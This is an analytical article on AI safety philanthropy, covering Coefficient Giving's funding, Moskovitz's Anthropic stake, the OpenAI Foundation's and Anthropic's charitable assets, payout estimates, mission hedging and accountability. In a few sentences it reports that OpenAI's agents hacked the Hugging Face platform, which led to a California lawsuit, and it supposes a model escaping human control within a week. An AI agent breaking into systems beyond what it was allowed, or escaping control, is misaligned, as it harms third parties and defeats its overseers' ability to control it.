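Tuna and Berger regard independence from public opinion as one of philanthropy's strengths. Tuna points out that governments have to justify themselves to voters and companies to shareholders, while donors face fewer constraints. Berger told Smith that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but no majority behind them. Their argument is persuasive for malaria nets, since the children who need them can't vote in donors' countries. It is less persuasive for AI law, which binds everyone in a country, including people who would vote against the donor's preferred rules. Coefficient can't pass laws, and elected officials have often ignored the people it funds. Even so, a private funder with this much influence over a public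 decision owes the public more information than the law requires.

### Weiss-Blatt's map of the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose earlier research Sacks used, published an updated map of the field's funding in October 2026. She is a critic of the movement and has publicly described it as top-down, not grassroots. Her total is $2.879 billion, of which she attributes about 71%, or $2.04 billion, to Coefficient. The total combines past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future giving.

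One can check Coefficient's part against other published figures:

| Period | Coefficient's AI safety funding | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| To 2023 | $330m | Campos and Schiff |
| 2024 | $168m | Coefficient |
| 2025 | $351m | Coefficient |
| 2026 | $1,000m | Coefficient's forecast, as a minimum |
| Total | $1,849m | |

The result is within about 10% of Weiss-Blatt's figure, which supports her account of the scale of Coefficient's giving. But more than half of the $1.849 billion is for 2026, and some of that was still a forecast when she published. The total through the end of 2025 was $849 million, and any influence Coefficient had on the policy debates of 2023 or on public opinion in 2025 came from that smaller sum. The figures also include the full value of multi-year grants, although the recipients have not yet received all the money.

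Transfers can inflate the total further. Coefficient gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot has since made more than $9 million in small grants. Adding both amounts counts some of the same dollars twice. This double counting matters more for the overall $2.879 billion than for Coefficient's share, because Coefficient would still be the original source in many cases even if the money were listed by who finally spent it.

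The 71% is close to the 72% for 2025 in Manifund's table. Manifund is part of the AI safety field, so a critic and an insider agree that one funder provides most of the money. The two figures cover different years and count different things, so the match is partly luck.

Neither percentage measures propaganda, because much of Coefficient's spending pays for technical research, and the $160 million for alignment at Resolution does not fund campaigning for stricter laws. Such research can still affect policy when its results alarm people, as Redwood's sometimes do. A fairer measure of political influence would separate research from advocacy, leave out forecasts and count each dollar once. Coefficient could make that possible by publishing a separate total for its policy grants.

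### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round and served as a board observer, who attends meetings but can't vote. Forbes India estimated that the stake was worth about $500 million in mid-November 2025. Anthropic's share price rose nearly sixfold between September 2025 and the company's listing in November 2026. If the Forbes India estimate used the September price and no shares have been sold since, the stake was worth about $2.9 billion at the listing. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the stake would be worth billions, which is consistent with that figure.

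The couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that any large return would go back into philanthropy and that the move should "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither the couple nor their foundation owns shares in OpenAI.

The transfer addresses the simplest conflict of interest, that Moskovitz might profit if his philanthropy helped Anthropic. But the couple still have a reason to favour the company, because they will have more to give to causes they care about if it does well, and less if a rule hurts it. Coefficient also supports Redwood, which helped investigate OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor. OpenAI itself chose Redwood, and there is no evidence that the shares affected Redwood's work. But outsiders could more easily trust such investigations if Coefficient's grantees examined Anthropic at least as closely.

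Although Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, he has worried in social media posts that the company, and AI generally, is advancing too fast for society to control, according to the Times. He told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety.

Coefficient adopted a stricter rule for new investments in October 2026. Manifund reports that Coefficient still expects to give mainly through grants but plans several investments in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, the shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, rather than stay with Coefficient or Good Ventures. The aim is for Coefficient to have no financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect. According to the malaria charity, Coefficient expects the total to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

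Coefficient's rule goes further than anything the three foundations that bought Anthropic shares have announced. Under the rule, a law that lowered the value of an AI company would not directly reduce the money available for Coefficient's next grant. Coefficient still has a weaker, indirect interest in the shares' value because it is also a large donor to the malaria charity. If the shares bring the charity an extra $100 million, Coefficient could give it less and spend the difference elsewhere. The charity also takes on the risk that shares in young companies will be worth little.

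The rule can't address personal ties. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less personal stake in the rivalry between the labs than others do. Coefficient could support that claim by letting people with no connection to either lab choose its grants for work that scrutinises Anthropic.

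## Foundations and donors whose wealth is shares in AI companies

Coefficient Giving plans to pass any shares it buys in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that it won't profit from firms its policy grants might affect. The OpenAI Foundation can't easily do the same, because nearly everything it owns is a stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's founders, many of its employees and a fund the company is planning are in a similar position. These donors could soon have far more money than anyone else for checking AI companies, and it would come from those same companies.

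### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that OpenAI began as. It received a 26% stake in the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and it appoints the company's directors. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion, more than any other American charity, according to a New York Times report on its latest tax return quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

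That total consists of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The rights are probably the foundation's bonus for a tenfold rise in OpenAI's share price.

OpenAI has become more valuable since then. In December 2026 it was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian news report. A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at that valuation, though new shares have probably diluted the foundation's stake somewhat since the restructuring.

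The foundation has so far given away very little of this. It made $7.6 million in grants in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which covers model safety, children's use of AI and defences against biological threats. WTOP News reports that it set no deadline. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, used *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* to promise at least $1 billion over the next year, some of which counts towards the $25 billion.

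By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It is therefore keeping its promise for the year, but at $1 billion a year it would take at least 25 years to fulfil the larger pledge.

In May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation set aside an initial $250 million to help workers and economies that AI disrupts. The money is meant to measure and forecast AI's effect on the economy, help people through near-term job losses, and find ways to share the gains widely, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers* (2026). The foundation will run some programmes itself and can give grants to organisations other than nonprofits, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*.

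### Whether it has to spend more

OpenAI's nonprofit doesn't currently have to meet the 5% minimum payout because it is still technically a public charity, as Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, explains in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 public conversation. Berger expects it to become a private foundation eventually. That seems likely, since many public charities qualify for that status by raising money from a wide range of donors, and OpenAI's nonprofit received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024.

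Five per cent of $167 billion is about $8.4 billion a year, nearly as much as the Gates Foundation's annual budget. The planned $1 billion is 0.6% of $167 billion. A 1% rise in OpenAI's share price over a year would add about $1.7 billion to the foundation's wealth, more than it would give away.

Becoming a private foundation could also force the OpenAI Foundation to sell shares, because of the usual 20% limit on business holdings. Its directors therefore have two reasons to keep it a public charity for as long as they can. All but one of them also sat on the company's board when OpenAI restructured.

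The foundation has good reasons to start slowly, however. Its shares are hard to sell because the company is private (Vox, *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?*, 2026). In August 2026 it was still hiring for more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations. A charity that went from $41 million to $8 billion in a year would probably waste a lot of the money. But these reasons will be much weaker in a few years.

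### Anthropic's fund, founders and fellows

On 18 October 2026, a month before its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the plan needs stockholders' approval. Before the listing, estimates of the fund's size ranged from $48 billion to $100 billion, depending on the valuation. At the listing price, 5% of the company was worth about $75 billion.

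The fund's value could also grow faster than Anthropic's. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the board may add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline not yet disclosed. Suppose the baseline is $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic's value rose by half to $2.25 trillion, the fund's stake could grow from 5% of the company, worth $75 billion, to 7%, worth $157.5 billion.

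The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, explains that this structure lets the fund give large sums to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Such a company is not subject to the 5% payout rule and doesn't have to publish a tax return as a charity does.

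Anthropic says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. This commitment stops the fund from buying political influence but doesn't restrict the company's own lobbying. It may also rule out grants to groups that campaign for stricter AI laws.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The company also added three shares for every one that early employees donated under a matching scheme. About half of its staff take part in donation matching. Together with the fund, these commitments cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $300 billion at the listing price.

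| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's planned fund | Anthropic's founders and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | About 26% of OpenAI | 5% of Anthropic, perhaps more later | About 15% of Anthropic |
| Value | $167bn at the end of 2025, up to $325bn at the price OpenAI is seeking | $75bn at listing | $225bn at listing |
| Who decides on grants | The foundation's board | Not yet announced | Each donor |
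| Required yearly payout | None while it is a public charity | None | Depends on where they put the money |

Anthropic already gives some money directly. In June 2026 it committed $200 million to studying and easing the effects of AI on jobs, and $150 million to Claude Corps, which will place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits for a year. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that at least 400 host organisations will each get a $10,000 grant and free Claude credits. CodePath, a nonprofit that helps low-income students into technology jobs, will manage the programme.

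Claude Corps trains its fellows to use Claude, so it will also bring Anthropic users. But $150 million for 400 hosts is $375,000 each, and few small charities would ever spend that much on software, so the programme is probably not just marketing. The OpenAI Foundation's second round of community grants gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits and let them choose any AI tool or none, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026), which creates much less dependence on one company.

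### Estimating the yearly giving

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, published the most widely quoted estimate of what these donors will give. TNW summarises the calculation. Ransohoff put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. If they give away 10% a year:

$370 billion × 0.10 = $37 billion a year

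That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but only about 6% of the roughly $600 billion Americans give to charity each year.

Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who took part in the conversation with Berger, thinks 10% may be far too high. In earlier waves of new wealth, rich people gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. The table applies several rates to Ransohoff's total and to $625 billion, the sum of the highest values in the previous table.

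| Share given each year | Of $370bn | Of $625bn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.7bn | $6.3bn |
| 1.5% | $5.6bn | $9.4bn |
| 5% | $18.5bn | $31bn |
| 10% | $37bn | $63bn |

The rate at which donors give affects annual giving far more than the valuation does. If donors give 1.5% of their wealth a year, nearly $260 billion of extra wealth adds less than $4 billion to annual giving. Raising the rate to 10% adds more than $30 billion a year, even on the smaller wealth total.

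Reich's rates describe what rich people give out of everything they own, whereas Ransohoff counted only money intended for charity, which people would presumably give away faster. But the OpenAI Foundation, which has no other use for its money, is currently giving 0.6% a year. Berger estimates that it accounts for about half of Ransohoff's total. If it stays at 0.6% and the Anthropic donors give 10%, the average is 5.3%, or about $20 billion a year.

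Much of the employees' money may go into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no minimum payout. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth*, from the newsletter worthmore, cites estimates that these funds could receive $12–32 billion of the windfall. Berger is less worried because the funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich replies that the industry doesn't publish figures for individual accounts, and that a few donors who empty their accounts quickly can raise the average even if many others leave their money untouched for decades.

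Giving could also be higher than Ransohoff expects. Some people at these companies think advanced AI will end scarcity within 10 or 20 years. As Reich points out, they have good reason to give the money away before then. Even if valuations doubled, donors would have to give about 13.5% a year to reach Ransohoff's highest figure of about $100 billion a year.

A small part of this money would greatly increase funding for AI governance. If donors gave $20 billion a year and spent 2% of it on checking AI companies, that would be $400 million a year, about 70% of what philanthropists gave to all AI safety and governance work in 2025.

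### If AI shares fall

Donors who give a fixed percentage of their wealth will give half as much if AI shares lose half their value. Ransohoff's $37 billion would fall to $18.5 billion, and a watchdog that relied on these donors might have to lay off half its staff. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", and that the money would disappear just when scrutiny was most needed.

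The value of a foundation's shares can change by billions of dollars for reasons unrelated to its work. The family foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang gained about $2.3 billion in one day, when the chipmaker's shares rose more than 30% on news of Huang's return as chief executive, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Comeback Triggers $2 Billion Windfall*. OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion but then sought $1.25 trillion. For a 26% shareholder, the difference is $39 billion, more than the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge.

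Whether scrutiny is most needed after a crash depends on what caused it:

- If AI turns out to be less capable than investors hoped, there is less to oversee, and a smaller budget may be enough.
- If an accident frightens investors, oversight becomes more urgent as the money for it shrinks.
- If competition destroys profits, AI may spread faster than ever while the companies' shares lose value. OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to cut some of their prices, Denar reports.

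TNW's warning is right about the second and third cases.

Most funding for AI oversight doesn't depend on these shares yet. Manifund expected the OpenAI Foundation to provide $250 million of the $1.85 billion that philanthropists would give to AI safety and governance in 2026. If the foundation halved its giving, the total would fall by about 7%. A general slump in AI shares would reduce the total by more than that, because Coefficient's money comes mainly from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also develops AI.

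If donors with AI shares increased their giving to $3 billion while everyone else continued to give $1.6 billion, halving the $3 billion would cut the total by a third, from $4.6 billion to $3.1 billion. That is still far more than the 2026 total of $1.85 billion, so the field would be better off for having had the money. The damage would come from expanding too quickly, since organisations would have hired people and signed leases expecting the larger budget to last.

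Donors can prevent most of this. A funder that pays a three-year grant in full at the start protects the recipient for three years. A funder that sells some shares each year and holds the proceeds in other assets can keep giving through a crash. The OpenAI Foundation has an unusual advantage because it spends so little of its wealth. Even if its $167 billion fell by 90%, spending $1 billion a year would use only 6% of what was left. The harder problem would be finding buyers for its shares during a panic.

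### Owning shares in an industry the foundation opposes

A foundation might also benefit from the link between share prices and harm. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has modelled a foundation that invests now, makes grants later and opposes an industry whose shares it could buy. If the industry earns the most when it does the most harm, its shares will be worth the most when grants against it are most useful. The foundation may then do best by owning more of the industry than an ordinary investor would, a strategy called mission hedging.

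Let R be what each dollar invested is worth when the foundation makes its grants, and g the good that each dollar of grants does at that time. The expected good from a dollar invested is:

E(R × g) = E(R) × E(g) + Cov(R, g)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when R and g tend to be high together. Suppose AI shares are equally likely to double or halve, while a diversified portfolio is certain to grow by 25%, which is the same average return. Suppose also that a dollar of grants does $2 of good if AI booms and $1 if it slumps. For each dollar invested:

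- AI shares do 0.5 × (2 × 2) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) = $2.25 of good.
- The diversified portfolio does 1.25 × 1.5 = about $1.88.

But if each dollar granted does $1 of good in a boom and $2 in a slump, the AI shares produce only $1.50 of good, 20% less than the diversified portfolio, which still produces about $1.88. In the previous case, the AI shares produced 20% more.

For mission hedging to work, several conditions have to hold:

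- The shares rise when the harm rises.
- Grants do more good when there is more harm.
- Owning the shares does not itself add much to the harm.
- The foundation remains willing to spend its gains on opposing the industry.

AI companies' valuations and AI risks rose together in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic became much more valuable, and OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. More capable models probably increase both profits and danger, so the two may keep rising together. But an accident bad enough to bring lawsuits or a ban would make the shares fall when the foundation needed them most.

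Whether grants do more good in a boom depends on how quickly the harm arrives. If AI displaces workers over ten years, a foundation that gets richer during that time can help more of them. But if a dangerous model escapes human control within a week, money that arrives afterwards is useless, so a foundation that expects this kind of catastrophe should spend early, even if its shares might be worth more later.

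The three foundations that bought Anthropic shares came close to making a mission hedge, since their stake was too small to affect what the company did. But they have not promised to spend their gain on AI governance, and without that promise the purchase is an ordinary investment that did well.

The OpenAI Foundation is a poor fit for the hedging model because it controls OpenAI and can reduce the harm directly, for example by stopping the release of an AI system. It also has all its wealth in one company, which is much riskier than a hedge needs to be.

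The Doris Duke Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, is doing the opposite. Its chief investment officer, Leena Bhutta, told Institutional Investor that the priority for its $2.2 billion portfolio is to add investments "not correlated to the AI cycle", such as European credit and cheap Japanese shares. The foundation still owns some data centres and AI developers. Bhutta's reason is that AI has become too expensive, but the change should also make the foundation's grantees safer in an AI crash. If AI booms, though, the foundation's budget will grow more slowly than the problems its AI grants address.

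Nobody knows whether AI oversight will need more money in a boom or after a crash, so a watchdog is safest with some funders who hold shares in AI companies and some who don't. But avoiding those shares only partly protects a foundation from a crash. Brian Neale, who manages the University of Nebraska Foundation's investments, wondered whether AI was propping up the whole American stock market. If it is, a slump in AI would hurt nearly every endowment.

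### Paying the company's critics

The OpenAI Foundation lists independent testing among the things it wants to fund. It and the company have both paid for outside safety research:

- In 2024 the nonprofit gave $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer. Together these were about a quarter of its grants that year.
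- In February 2026 the company gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the money brought the fund's total to more than £27 million, and that OpenAI has no say in which projects it supports.

The research could well reveal faults in OpenAI's models. But a researcher who studies how to control AI does a different job from a watchdog that checks whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

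Vox found that several of the foundation's first community grants went to members of EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that campaigned against the company's restructuring. The grants were unrestricted, so recipients could continue their campaign. This is evidence that the foundation doesn't punish critics, at least when they also do other work. If the grants made recipients more cautious, that would be hard to detect, because outsiders can't see a campaign that a charity decided not to start.

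The $250 million economic programme will be a better test. One obvious way to share the gains from AI is to tax AI companies. If a grantee's proposal led to a tax that lowered OpenAI's value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $7 billion, or 28 times the programme's budget. A foundation that wanted credible research would guarantee funding for several years and let somebody else choose the researchers.

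Critics doubt that these donors can be independent. Bella DeVaan, a co-author of *Gilded Giving 2026*, told Gamboa that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". DeVaan thinks AI companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves or define their own charitable duties, and wants governments to regulate the companies more strictly and do their own research on AI's harms. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) calls the giving "a form of reputation management" by companies that expect the public to turn against them.

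Catherine Bracy, who leads the campaign group TechEquity, made a similar complaint about OpenAI, telling Vox that the foundation and company are "never going to make a decision that is bad for the company". TechEquity received $500,000 from Humanity AI's pooled fund, so critics like Bracy do have other sources of funding.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, responded to the general doubt about mixing profit and mission by saying that Anthropic runs its research and business teams separately and wants to be open when the researchers find "AI is doing bad things". The company will also tell investors about decisions that conflict with its commercial interests. These practices may make Anthropic more honest than its competitors, but they don't address DeVaan's objection, which is about who makes the decisions.

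The OpenAI Foundation's senior staff have close ties to OpenAI, although the foundation describes itself as a separate nonprofit that operates independently of the company. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the programme that will pay for independent testing, co-founded OpenAI. Anna Makanju, who runs the foundation's work with civil society, was an OpenAI vice president. But the foundation recruited its head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, from Coefficient. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once advised Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board. OpenAI had promised to add a second director from outside the company's board by late October, and Christiano may be that director.

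The foundation could probably help critics more with its authority than with its money. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research and three other organisations examine its systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. For example, Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The foundation appoints the company's directors so, unlike an ordinary funder, it could press them to keep Altman's promise.

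### Who can hold these donors to account

California's attorney general has the most power over the OpenAI Foundation. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose. In November 2026 it sued both the foundation and the company over the Hugging Face hack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to them together as "OpenAI" and accuses them of testing, without proper safeguards, models they knew to be dangerous.

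OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has worked extensively to understand and fix the problem (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The suit makes it more awkward for the foundation to fund critics. If a grantee finds that OpenAI's safeguards are weak, the state could use the findings against the foundation that paid for them, so the foundation's lawyers would have good reason to prefer grants for Alzheimer's research. And if the court made the foundation pay penalties, it would pay them from the charitable assets that the attorney general negotiated to protect.

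Still, the public can see the OpenAI Foundation's tax returns, and a state official can sue it on the public's behalf. Anthropic's fund will answer to Anthropic unless the company gives anyone else a say. Anthropic has promised to publish a report on its public benefit work and to announce the fund's governance in the coming months. The most important detail will be whether anyone outside the company can approve a grant that Anthropic's managers don't want to make.
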